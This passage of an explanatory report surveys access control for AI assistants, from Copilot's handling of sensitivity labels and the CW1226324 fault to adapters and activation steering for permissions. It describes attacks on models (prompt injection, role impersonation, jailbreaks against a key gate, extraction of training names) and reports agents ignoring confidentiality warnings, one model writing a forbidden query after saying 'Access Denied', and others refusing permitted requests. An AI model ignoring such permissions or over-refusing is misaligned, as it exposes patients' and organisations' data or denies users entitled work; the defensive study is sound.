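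A person can view a file without copying it, but for a language model the two acts are almost the same, because software has to copy the decrypted text into the model's context before the model can process it. Microsoft therefore had to decide how its existing VIEW and EXTRACT rights should apply to AI systems. With VIEW alone, a model may give the user a link to the file but may not summarise it. With EXTRACT, it may read the content and summarise it for the user who asked.

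### What Copilot may do with a protected file

Purview is Microsoft's collection of tools for classifying and protecting company data. Its sensitivity labels are tags such as "Confidential" that people or software attach to files and emails. An administrator can set a label to encrypt the file with a particular list of rights, but a label can also work as a tag with no encryption. Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, checks the rights of the person using it. Microsoft documents these outcomes:

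| Protection on the file | Copilot searching stored files | Copilot while the user has the file open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted, user has VIEW and EXTRACT | can summarise it | works |
| Encrypted, user has only VIEW | can only give a link | unavailable |
| Double Key Encryption | does not return it | unavailable |

Double Key Encryption requires two keys, one held by the customer where Microsoft can't access it. Microsoft says Copilot can't open a password-protected document unless the user has already opened it in the same application. Microsoft also applies the EXTRACT rule to Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks across several applications.

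EXTRACT covers both copying by a person and summarising by Copilot, so a hospital can't use it to allow one and forbid the other. Suppose the label on psychiatric notes gives the treating psychiatrists VIEW but not EXTRACT. Copilot can't summarise the notes, but the psychiatrists can't paste a sentence from them into a referral either. Withholding EXTRACT also doesn't stop Copilot from summarising notes for the psychiatrist who encrypted them, because Microsoft always gives the person who encrypts a file every right to it, whatever the label says.

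A separate label setting, BlockContentAnalysisServices, avoids the first problem. It prevents Office applications from sending a labelled file's content to Microsoft's online services for analysis, without changing what the user may copy by hand. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026), an article for administrators, traces the setting to mid-2024, when Microsoft offered it for marking individual documents that Copilot should not process. At first it blocked only some content-analysis services. Microsoft's *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* (2026) announced that the setting would cover all of them in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, with general release starting in mid-June 2026.

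The block also turns off text predictions, suggested replies and, in the older version of Outlook, a check that warns people before they send sensitive data. Administrators can turn it on only by typing a command, because the ordinary settings page doesn't show it. Search tools can still find a blocked file because it remains indexed, so the block protects the file's content but doesn't hide its existence.

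When a user asks Copilot in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook to draft something from a labelled file, the draft inherits the file's label and any encryption that comes with it. If there are several sources, the draft takes the label with the highest priority. Kusenberg (2026) reports in *Copilot Created the Document* that a release on 1 July 2026 extended this to other files that Copilot generates. Kusenberg, an IT consultant, had Copilot turn a conversation about a fictional acquisition into a Word report, and the report was labelled "Highly Confidential" although nobody had asked for a label. Copilot also wrote that the report had kept its classification, but Kusenberg points out that the model generated this statement, so the real evidence is the label shown in Word.

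Copilot gives a draft the same label as its source, regardless of what the draft contains. A draft that uses only an appointment date from a psychiatric file gets the same label as one that repeats the diagnosis. The user can then replace the label, or remove it if the organisation doesn't require one. Copilot can't pass on a label when the author chose the permitted readers by hand, or when someone encrypted the source separately from its label. In those cases, the user can't send the text to the new file.

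### Documented exceptions

Microsoft lists several cases in which Copilot can use content despite a missing right or an unread label. If someone encrypts a file separately from its label and withholds the EXTRACT right, Copilot Chat can still return the content to a user with VIEW. In the Edge browser, Copilot can draw on an encrypted document in the active tab without EXTRACT, unless the organisation has set up a further control. In both cases the encryption works as designed, but the software already has the decrypted text and does not enforce the EXTRACT restriction.

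Copilot does not recognise labels on Teams meetings and chats, or on data that arrives from outside Microsoft 365 through plugins. Items inside a team or website do not inherit its label. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, checks the access rights of the person who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel, so it can summarise a document for people who cannot open it. Bhatt and colleagues wanted to prevent this kind of leak by checking every participant's rights.

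Labels also protect only what somebody has labelled. WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a control that will keep unlabelled items out of Cowork's answers if they are classified as sensitive, with release estimated for January 2027.

### The CW1226324 fault

If a label doesn't encrypt an item, an administrator can still restrict Copilot's use of it with a data loss prevention (DLP) rule, which blocks certain uses of certain data. For example, a rule might exclude every file and email labelled "Confidential". Copilot may then list such an item among its sources but should not process its content. Microsoft notes that these rules do not cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025 or files that a user uploads into a prompt, and that a change to a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

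In early 2026 this control failed for two email folders. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails in their Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though their organisations had DLP rules against it. Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February and blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from those folders despite their labels.

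The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reconstructs the rest from Microsoft's alerts. Microsoft found the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault. A week later it recorded the fault as ongoing since 21 January, but did not make clear whether the rule stopped working on that date or someone first noticed the problem then. The first alert described the problem only as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", and few people noticed until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later. By 20 February the fix had reached most of the affected systems, according to TechInformed (2026). Microsoft did not disclose in its public notices how many organisations were affected, how many emails were processed, or when the defect entered the code.

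Office365ITPros also tested the rule after the fix arrived. It sent a message labeled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. Office365ITPros argues that Microsoft should have caught the fault with the same kind of test, since confidential messages normally end up in Sent Items.

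Microsoft said in its defence that Copilot had shown nobody anything they were not already authorised to see. In a statement carried in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the company said that users had written the emails themselves and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". It conceded that Copilot is meant to exclude protected content and had not done so. The policies were intact only in the sense that the administrators' rules were still there, since the mechanism that should have enforced them was not working for those folders. Describing the emails as the user's own may also be too narrow, because a sent reply often quotes the message it answers. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) presumes that Copilot could read such threads whole, though Microsoft has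 not confirmed this.

It isn't clear whether any of the summarised messages were encrypted. Microsoft's statement and the published wording of its advisory mention confidential labels, which may or may not encrypt, but not encryption. The usual EXTRACT check would probably have allowed Copilot to summarise most encrypted messages in Sent Items and Drafts, because people keep every right to email they encrypt themselves. Copilot should not have been able to summarise messages under Double Key Encryption, because it cannot decrypt them.

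### Why the user's right is not the assistant's right

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls Microsoft's defence true but irrelevant, because the rules governed what the AI system could process, not what the user could read. In the formula for effective rights, the defence shows only that the emails were in U, the set the user may read. The administrators had used the DLP rule to remove them from A, the set the assistant may read.

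An organisation can have good reasons to make A smaller than U. If a psychiatrist asks an assistant to summarise an old email instead of rereading it, the summary is a second copy in different words. Microsoft stores Copilot's prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, where the organisation can later search them. Text in an assistant's context can also shape later answers, and a prompt injection can make the assistant send it elsewhere. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in John's *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026), says companies counted on the effort of searching to deter curious people, and that assistants remove that effort.

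The defence does limit how serious the fault was. If no one received another person's email, the incident broke the organisation's rules on AI processing but did not leak email between people. The same fault would still have broken a hospital's promise to patients that no AI system would process their psychiatric notes.

### Attribute-based encryption

In rights management, a service runs code that reads the policy and decides whether to release the key. Attribute-based encryption builds that decision into the decryption itself. Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters (2007) set out the version most relevant here in *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*. A trusted authority gives each person a secret key that carries attributes, such as a job or a team. Whoever encrypts a file chooses a formula over those attributes, and a key can decrypt the file only if its attributes satisfy the formula.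 For a psychiatric note the formula might be:

(psychiatrist AND patient 417's care team) OR records officer

In practice the scheme encrypts the file's ordinary key K, which in turn encrypts the file. The encrypting software picks a random number s to hide K and distributes s according to the formula. For an OR, each branch gets s. For an AND, the software splits s into two random-looking parts that add up to s, so one part alone reveals nothing about s. It then encrypts each part under one attribute. A psychiatrist on the care team can recover both parts and combine them, while a psychiatrist from another team can recover only one.

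Two people might try to pool their keys, say a psychiatrist from another team and a nurse who is on the right one. To prevent this, the authority mixes a different random number r into every person's key. If α is the authority's own secret and Z is a fixed public value, the quantity that hides K is Z^(αs), and a reader obtains it by a division:

Z^(αs) = Z^((α + r)s) ÷ Z^(rs)

The reader computes the first term on the right from the general part of the key and the second from the attribute parts. The two values of r cancel only if all the parts belong to the same person's key. The psychiatrist's and the nurse's keys contain different values of r, so combining parts from both gives a useless result.

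A hospital can give an AI assistant its own key without the attributes needed to open psychiatric notes. A bug like CW1226324 could not then let the assistant open a note with that key, because there is no software check to skip. The original scheme can't directly express "anyone except an AI system", since its formulas cannot require that a key lack an attribute. The hospital would have to create an attribute such as "human clinician" and leave it out of every assistant's key.

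But the encryption doesn't restrict who or what uses a key. If the assistant runs with the psychiatrist's key, it can decrypt whatever the psychiatrist can. It can also read any note the psychiatrist opens and pastes into the conversation. Withdrawing access is harder than with a central service, because an old key keeps working until it expires or the hospital re-encrypts the files. The attributes also describe the person, so the formula can't distinguish a psychiatrist preparing for an appointment from the same psychiatrist writing to the patient's employer, unless the authority issues a separate key for each task.

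### Releasing keys only to known software

A key service can keep a user's key from an assistant only if it can identify the software requesting it. A password or login token isn't enough, because an agent can present the same token as a person. Remote attestation uses the processor to provide evidence of which software is making the request. Recent server chips from Intel and AMD can run software in protected memory that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, is not supposed to be able to read. Nvidia offers similar protection for the processors that run large models.

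When the software starts, the chip computes a hash of the loaded code, a short number that changes if even one character of the code changes. The software requests a file key from the key service, which sends back a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse an old report. The software then creates a new public and private key pair inside the protected memory. The chip signs a report containing the hash, the random number and the new public key, using a signing key whose origin the manufacturer certifies. If the signature is valid and the hash matches a program on the service's approved list, the service encrypts the file key with the new public key, so that only the software in that protected memory can decrypt it.

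A hospital could approve two programs, a plain viewer with no connection to a language model and an AI assistant. The service would release keys for discharge records to both programs, but keys for psychiatric notes only to the viewer. A psychiatrist could log in to either program, but the assistant would still get no key to the notes. If the hash also covers the model's parameters and the release filter, the hospital can verify that nobody has swapped the model or removed the filter.

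Attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code is correct. CW1226324 came from an error in Microsoft's own program, and an approved program with the same error would have passed the check. The hash also does not show what a model will do with a hostile letter in its context. The approved viewer has to display the note on a screen, and an agent that controls the psychiatrist's desktop could take a screenshot. Every software update changes the hash, so the hospital must review and approve each new version or trust the supplier to do it.

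The hardware can fail too. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract signing keys from fully updated machines, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key can forge a report for any program. A hospital that runs its own servers in a locked room is less exposed to this attack than one that relies on an unfamiliar data centre.

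### Flags with no lock behind them

Most text on the web has no encryption that would keep an AI system out, because its owners want people to read it. They can only publish a request. The oldest kind of request is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated programs should not fetch. A program that ignores the file receives the pages anyway. The formal specification, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), states that its rules are "not a form of access authorization".

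Robots.txt also can't express much about purpose. A newspaper may want a search engine to list an article but not want an AI company to train on it, and robots.txt can't separate the two uses if the same program collects pages for both. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group to define a common vocabulary for such preferences. Its drafts let a publisher attach a statement to a page or a whole site, such as one asking that the content not be used to train AI models. The group left technical enforcement out of its task, so even a more precise statement will work only if whoever receives it chooses to comply.

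Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) measured bots' compliance with robots.txt in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*. They changed the robots.txt rules on websites at their university and followed 130 self-declared bots in the access logs for 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. TollBit, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% at the end of 2024. Such counts tend to miss bots that pose as ordinary browsers, which would make the true share higher.

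A flag inside an organisation works no better if nothing enforces it. In *PrivacyPeek*, some agents ignored confidentiality warnings. A Purview label without encryption is also only a flag, and the DLP rule enforced it until the rule failed for two folders.

Flags are still useful when the company reading them has a reputation to lose, or when a law or contract requires it to respect them. They let a cooperative developer learn what each owner wants without negotiating with every website. An owner who doesn't want to rely on cooperation has to put the pages behind a login or block the bots at the server. Neither step recovers copies that crawlers have already collected for training.

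## Data a model has learned: exclusion from training and permissions inside the model

Logins and published requests come too late for text that a developer has already used in training. For each passage, the training software adjusts every parameter by the same rule:

new value = old value − step size × slope of the error

The slope is the rate at which the model's prediction error grows as the parameter rises. The next passage then changes the same parameters again. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 10,000 discharge letters and 500 psychiatric notes. Each parameter ends up at its starting value plus thousands of small changes. The finished model stores only these totals and has no record of which document caused which change.

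An ordinary language model uses the same parameters to answer a receptionist's question about appointments and a psychiatrist's question about a diagnosis. A permission check therefore has no separate part of the model to guard, and a hospital can only block the whole model or none of it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe learned knowledge as entangled and spread across the network. They consider it nearly impossible to separate the knowledge that belongs to one permission without damaging the model's general abilities.

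The hospital could limit the model to people who are allowed to read every training document, as Microsoft does with Copilot Tuning. To let more people use it, the hospital has to leave the restricted documents out of training or control how the model uses what it learned from them.

### What exclusion does to a model

If the psychiatric notes never enter training, no prompt can extract them from the parameters. The psychiatrists' assistant can still fetch a single note through a permission check, but the model doesn't learn patterns across the notes, such as how the hospital's clinicians usually word a referral. Exclusion also removes whole documents rather than individual facts, so if discharge letters that remain in training mention psychiatric drugs, the model can still learn something about patients' diagnoses from them.

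Developers of biological AI models have tried exclusion on a large scale, because they worry that a model trained on viruses could help someone design a more dangerous one. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for two models. ESM3, which generates proteins, performed noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers withheld viral proteins from training. Evo 2 learns from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and the model did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans.

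Some of the same researchers then tested whether fine-tuning could undo the exclusion. They trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human-infecting viruses and measured its perplexity on other, held-back sequences from such viruses. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sequence. For DNA, which has four letters, guessing evenly scores 4 and perfect prediction scores 1. Fine-tuning lowered the perplexity and improved the model's predictions of which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. It therefore restored some of the missing ability, but how much can't be determined from this comparison, because the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the original Evo 2 and not with a version trained on all the viral data from the start.

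Once a developer has published a model's parameters, excluding data from training protects the model only while that data is hard to get, because anyone with the data and enough computing power can train the model on it. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control access to the data before it reaches AI developers.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The proposal sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels despite the similar name. Data belongs to a level if someone could reasonably expect it to help an AI system learn the properties listed for that level. Each level includes the technical controls of the one below and adds more.

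| Level | What the data could teach an AI system | Condition for access | Technical controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None | None required, monitoring optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, detection of unusual use, download limits, risk scores, a record of the user's purpose |
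| BDL-2 | How viruses likely to cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist or escape detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks, detection of unusual use across institutions |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the use | Secure research environment, protected hardware, decoy records, checks on typing and cursor patterns |
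| BDL-4 | What makes potential human pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known natural forms | Screening in advance | Records of the data's origin and handling, facial recognition, monitoring models trained jointly by institutions |

In the secure environments for the top two levels, approved researchers send their programs to the data rather than receiving the data themselves, and only results that pass a check may leave. OpenSAFELY in England already works this way for health records. Researchers who train a model inside such an environment could carry the data's effects out in the model's parameters, so Bloomfield and colleagues propose banning the export of raw parameters from models trained on high-hazard data. They note that existing environments have proved themselves in uses other than large AI training runs, which may need special computing clusters.

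The criterion "reasonably anticipated" is open to interpretation, and Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the same phrase in existing US rules on dangerous research. They want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board that would replace the criterion with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, they regard the levels as hypotheses that need testing.

### Objections to withholding data

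Much viral data is already public, and no rule can remove every copy. The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not stop someone from fine-tuning a model on sequences downloaded years ago. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the greatest risk to come from functional data, which links changes in a virus to effects such as how easily it spreads. Such data takes money and expertise to produce, so controls on future measurements could still matter. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can infer function well enough this way, restricting functional data will achieve less, and the authors accept that the levels would need revision.

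Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. Under a proposed exemption, policymakers would lift the controls on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This puts the benefit of rapid sharing ahead of the risk of misuse when researchers need the data most urgently. Data released under the exemption would stay available afterwards.

The concern that controls would slow ordinary research is harder to dismiss, because earlier controls have done so. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues propose narrow definitions that leave most data unrestricted, guaranteed deadlines, appeals to a neutral body, and public money for the secure environments. They also think controls would help open science, because developers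 could publish models with less worry if the data needed to make them dangerous were restricted. The controls will not work for long unless other countries with large biology laboratories adopt similar rules, because data moves easily across borders.

### A separate adapter for each domain

Excluding data from training keeps the knowledge from everyone. A hospital may instead want a model that uses what it learned from psychiatrists' notes when helping psychiatrists, but not when helping receptionists. The hospital can do this by storing what the model learns from the notes separately from the rest of the model.

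The usual tool is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies a finished model. Most adapters use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model keeps its parameters in large tables of numbers. A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. When the model runs, it uses the original table plus their product:

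W' = W + B × A

B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. If the hospital trains one adapter on discharge records and another on psychiatric notes, the effect of the notes is stored in a separate file, and an ordinary permission check can restrict access to that file.

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, built such a system. They group an organisation's records into domains, so that the same credentials open every record in a domain, and train one adapter per domain. A user submits a question with their credentials. Software outside the model verifies the credentials and activates the adapters for the user's domains, and the model answers using its original parameters and those adapters. The design assumes that users cannot tamper with their credentials.

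The researchers tested two models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five public datasets with three to ten domains each. One of their two measures of separation between domains is the Domain Distinguishability Index. To calculate it, an auditor activates one domain's adapter and gives the model passages from that domain's training data mixed with passages from another domain. The auditor then uses a program to try to tell the two apart, for example by how well the model predicts each passage. The score is the chance that the program ranks a random training passage above a random passage from the other domain, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score is good here because it confirms that the adapter for the intended domain is the one in use, although privacy researchers normally want this score to be low.

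The other measure, the Utility Gap Index, compares answers to the same domain's questions with the right and the wrong adapter:

gap = | usefulness with the domain's own adapter − usefulness with another domain's adapter |

On four of the datasets, average distinguishability was between 0.93 and 1.00 for every attack program. The utility gap was largest on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in ten subject areas, where the share of exactly correct answers differed by about 0.5. The gap was close to zero on the fifth dataset, PubMedQA. The researchers had created its ten domains by automatically grouping similar medical questions, so each adapter learned from similar material. Distinguishability on PubMedQA was still 0.77 or higher.

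*Permissioned LLMs* treats distinguishability as the better measure of whether access control works. Distinguishability shows that the switch between adapters works, but a hospital also needs to know what an unauthorised user can find out, and the utility gap measures that more directly. The PubMedQA result is a reason for caution. The receptionist's adapter was not trained on psychiatric notes, but if it was trained on records that discuss the same patients and drugs, it may answer some of the same questions. Every user also still has access to what the original model learned.

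Giving a user access to more than one domain is harder. For two domains, the system can activate both adapters, merge them, or use one adapter trained on both domains. On SimpleQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap in exact answers was 0.20 for activating both, 0.18 for merging and 0.59 for joint training. Separately trained adapters interfere with each other, so the authorised user gets worse answers. Joint training avoids this, but ten domains have 45 possible pairs and 1,023 combinations in total, each of which might need its own adapter. The method also does not support deep hierarchies of overlapping domains, which hospitals and companies often have.

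*AC-LoRA* compares the user's question with the documents each adapter was trained on, selects the closest adapters among those the user may use, and merges their responses. It therefore doesn't activate every permitted adapter for every question.

*PermDoRA* (2026) tested related adapters and found much weaker separation. The distinguishability score averaged 0.65 across three SimpleQA areas, compared with 0.98 for the same kind of attack in the earlier study. On art questions, the model's accuracy was 0.5% without the art module and 16% with it, so the model had almost none of this knowledge until the module was active. These figures depend heavily on how developers train and combine the adapters, so a hospital would have to measure its own.

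### A key that selects the adapter

LOCKET moves the choice of adapter inside the model. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, train a revealing adapter on an organisation's original text and a defended adapter on the same text with personal details masked. An authorised user's request begins with a secret key of 20 letters and digits, which the organisation has added to the model's vocabulary as a single token.

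The unmodified model processes the request once, and a small network called a gate reads the model's activations at the key's position. The gate assigns a probability to each adapter and selects the most likely one. If the key is wrong or missing, the gate selects the defended adapter. The software then removes the key, and the model generates its answer with the selected adapter. For example, a user with the right key may see a name in a court document where a user without it sees a mask.

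A prompt injection later in the text cannot change which adapter the gate chooses. The models used here process text from left to right, so the activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones. The key comes immediately after the marker that opens the text, so nothing an attacker writes later affects the activations there. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested the gate with 3,922 prompts, including jailbreaks and misplaced keys, and it chose correctly every time. They also tried all 128,259 tokens in one model's vocabulary in the key's position, and only the real key selected the revealing adapter.

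They then measured what an attacker could learn about people in the training text. In a ranking attack, the attacker takes a passage with a name missing, tries 50 candidate names and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. In an extraction attack, the attacker has the model generate text and searches it for personal details from the training data. The table gives results for judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

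| Model | Names guessed, correct key | Names guessed, wrong or no key | Details extracted, correct key | Details extracted, wrong or no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.4% | 11.8% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.0% | 11.6% | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.7% | 5.3% | 8.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.6% | 7.5% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.8% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Random guessing would find 2% of the names, so the attacker still does better than chance without a key. Much of that advantage may come from the surrounding text, since a passage about an official in Kyiv, for example, makes some candidates more plausible than others. In another test with Llama 3.2 1B, the attacker still found 7.7% of the names using an adapter trained only on restaurant and business reviews, not the court judgments.

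The defended adapter leaks any personal details that the masking misses. On Yelp reviews, Qwen3 8B revealed 4.8% of the personal details with the key and 2.1% without it, a much smaller reduction than on the court judgments. Masking also leaves the rest of each document in training, so an attacker may still detect that the document was there. In a test of such detection, the score was 0.69 with the correct key, 0.63 with a masked adapter and 0.50, or chance, with an adapter trained under differential privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the result.

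LOCKET does not protect against an authorised user who misuses the answers, or against a stolen key until the organisation replaces it. Shaaban and Elmahallawy have not tested it against attackers who adapt to the gate's behaviour or try to recover the key over many conversations. A hospital could avoid some of these risks by having an ordinary program check the user's login and load the adapter, as in Permissioned LLMs. The program would not need a trained network to recognise a key, and the key would not have to pass through the model.

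### Steering a model that has the knowledge

With separate adapters, the changes learned from restricted data are used only when the software selects them. Other designs run a single model with all of its knowledge and add a control meant to keep the restricted part out of the answer. The organisation then has one model to maintain, and a partly authorised user can get a partial answer. But the knowledge is present during every request, so it can leak if the control fails. Someone who copies the parameters can also run the model without the control.

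In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control* (AAAC), Zhang, Sun and colleagues gave a model the same question under different permissions and found that its activations formed distinguishable groups, most clearly in the middle layers. They average the activations for each permission to get an anchor, a typical point for questions asked under that permission. The method uses a small set of labelled examples and does not change the model's parameters.

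When a user asks a question, the system measures how far the activations lie from the anchor for the user's permission and adds up the distances across the selected layers. If the total is below a lower threshold, the model answers normally. If it is above an upper threshold, the system refuses. In between, it pulls the activations towards the permitted anchor and pushes them away from the others:

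new activations = h + α × (permitted anchor − h) − β × sum of (forbidden anchor − h)

Here h stands for the current activations, and the researchers set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02. For a single number, suppose h is 10, the permitted anchor is 4 and the only forbidden anchor is 12. The new value is 10 − 3.6 − 0.04 = 6.36, much closer to the permitted anchor. The model then continues from the altered activations and writes its answer.

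Zhang and colleagues tested this on 11,000 invented questions for five company departments, including finance and legal. They measured violations by counting terms that the user's department is not allowed to receive. They also ran attacks in which the user pretends to have another role.

| Condition | Violation rate, three models | Successful attacks, three models |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 2.5% to 4.7% | 89% to 92% |
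| Rules in the prompt | 1.8% to 3.3% | 28% to 31% |
| AAAC | 0.5% to 0.9% | 8% to 10% |

AAAC made responses 10% to 25% slower. It clearly outperformed written rules in this test, but about one attack in ten still succeeded, and an attacker can usually try more than once. The violation count may also miss a forbidden fact stated in different words. The researchers used the models as published, without training them on a company's secrets, so the test shows whether answers go outside a department's area but not whether AAAC can hide a particular fact that a model has learned.

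It is also unclear how much the pull towards the permitted anchor contributes. When the researchers varied its strength, the violation rate was 1.3% both with no pull and at the setting they chose, and ranged from zero to 2% at the settings in between. Some of the benefit may come from the refusals instead. The researchers set the lower threshold so that 5% of permitted questions in their calibration data would exceed it, and the system would alter or refuse the answers to those questions. They expect difficulty with questions that belong to several departments, and they tested only single questions, not conversations in which a user collects a secret piece by piece.

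*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from much the same team, learns the correction from examples. The team found that changing permissions affects activations along only a few directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, whose activations at each position consist of 3,584 numbers, 13 directions captured 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns such a set of directions and a separate adjustment for each permission, and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The test used medical-system documents placed in the model's context, with four roles and four permission levels per role. Between 0% and 2.5% of answers revealed something beyond the user's level. A hospital could use such a method for records that an assistant has already retrieved, but at the 2.5% rate, one answer in forty would still reveal something the user isn't permitted to see.

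A developer can also train the suppression into the model. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add to each query a subtle signal that depends on who is asking, and train the model to give sensitive information only when the signal marks an authorised user. The same parameters then hold both the sensitive information and the rule for releasing it.

### Having the model apply the permission rules

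The simplest form of suppression is to give a model the rules and have it refuse. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, measured how well this works for database questions, where every request has a correct decision. The model turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. A hospital's rules might let a clerk read the names and appointments in a patient table but not the diagnosis column. If the clerk asks which patients have depression, the model should refuse, because answering requires that column.

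The researchers took two existing collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and added four roles to each database. One role can read everything, one can read only some tables, one can read only some columns of every table, and one can read very little. This produced about 19,600 cases from Spider's 153 databases and 35,800 from BIRD's 80 larger and more complicated ones. An ordinary program determined the right decision for each case by comparing the tables and columns needed to answer the question with the role's permissions.

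They compared three designs. In the single-step design, a model reads the rules and either writes the query or refuses. In the two-step design, one model writes the query without seeing the rules, and another checks the query against them. In the third, the researchers fine-tuned a model on Spider examples of permitted and refused requests. They scored refusals by F1, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were correct) with recall (the share of forbidden requests that the model refused):

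F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 without worked examples in the prompt. A dash means that the researchers did not fine-tune that model.

| Model | Spider, one step | Spider, separate check | Spider, fine-tuned | BIRD, one step | BIRD, separate check | BIRD, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | – | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.83 | 0.88 | – | 0.76 | 0.85 | – |
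| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The separate check improved every model on both collections. On Spider, it raised the share of forbidden requests that GPT-4o-mini refused from 71% to 86%. A fine-tuned Mistral did best on Spider, refusing 93% of forbidden requests. But on BIRD, which was not in its training data, only 56% of its refusals were correct, so it refused many requests from people who had permission. These models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

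Every design performed worse with longer policies. The two-step design scored 0.90 with short BIRD policies, which averaged 2,700 characters, and 0.69 with long ones, which averaged 22,700. Klisura and colleagues also report that wrongly permitted requests rose from 5.5% to 33% in this design, but this conflicts with their recall figure for the same long policies, which implies that the checker refused 97% of forbidden requests. Errors clearly increased, but it is uncertain how many were leaks and how many were needless refusals.

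Some failures would be hard to notice from a count of refusals. Smaller models such as Mistral sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. In large databases, models also invented column names or confused similar ones, so the query no longer matched the rule that should have blocked it.

A hospital can avoid these errors for database questions. The program that determined the right decisions needs only the query and the role's permissions, and PostgreSQL, the database system used in the study, can enforce such permissions when a query runs. Such a program can't check an answer drawn from a model's parameters, because there are no tables or columns to check.

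## Tracking labelled data through an agent's work

Data that an agent retrieves comes from a known file, table or mailbox, so software can label it on arrival. Information-flow control does this, copies the label to everything derived from the data, and checks the labels before each tool call. A permission check can decide whether a psychiatrist's assistant may open a patient's notes, while information-flow control can also decide who may receive a summary of them. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends it for this purpose, but warns that a language model mixes all its inputs, which makes it hard to tell which of them a given sentence of its output depends on.

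### How labels combine

A label can be a list of permitted readers. Suppose A, B and C may read a patient's discharge record, while B, C and D may read the psychiatric notes. If the assistant writes a summary from both, only people who may read both sources may receive it:

readers of the summary = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A is not allowed to have the summary because it could contain something from the notes, and D is not allowed to have it because it could contain something from the discharge record. The rule applies even if the summary mentions only an appointment date, as with the labels that Copilot passes on to its drafts.

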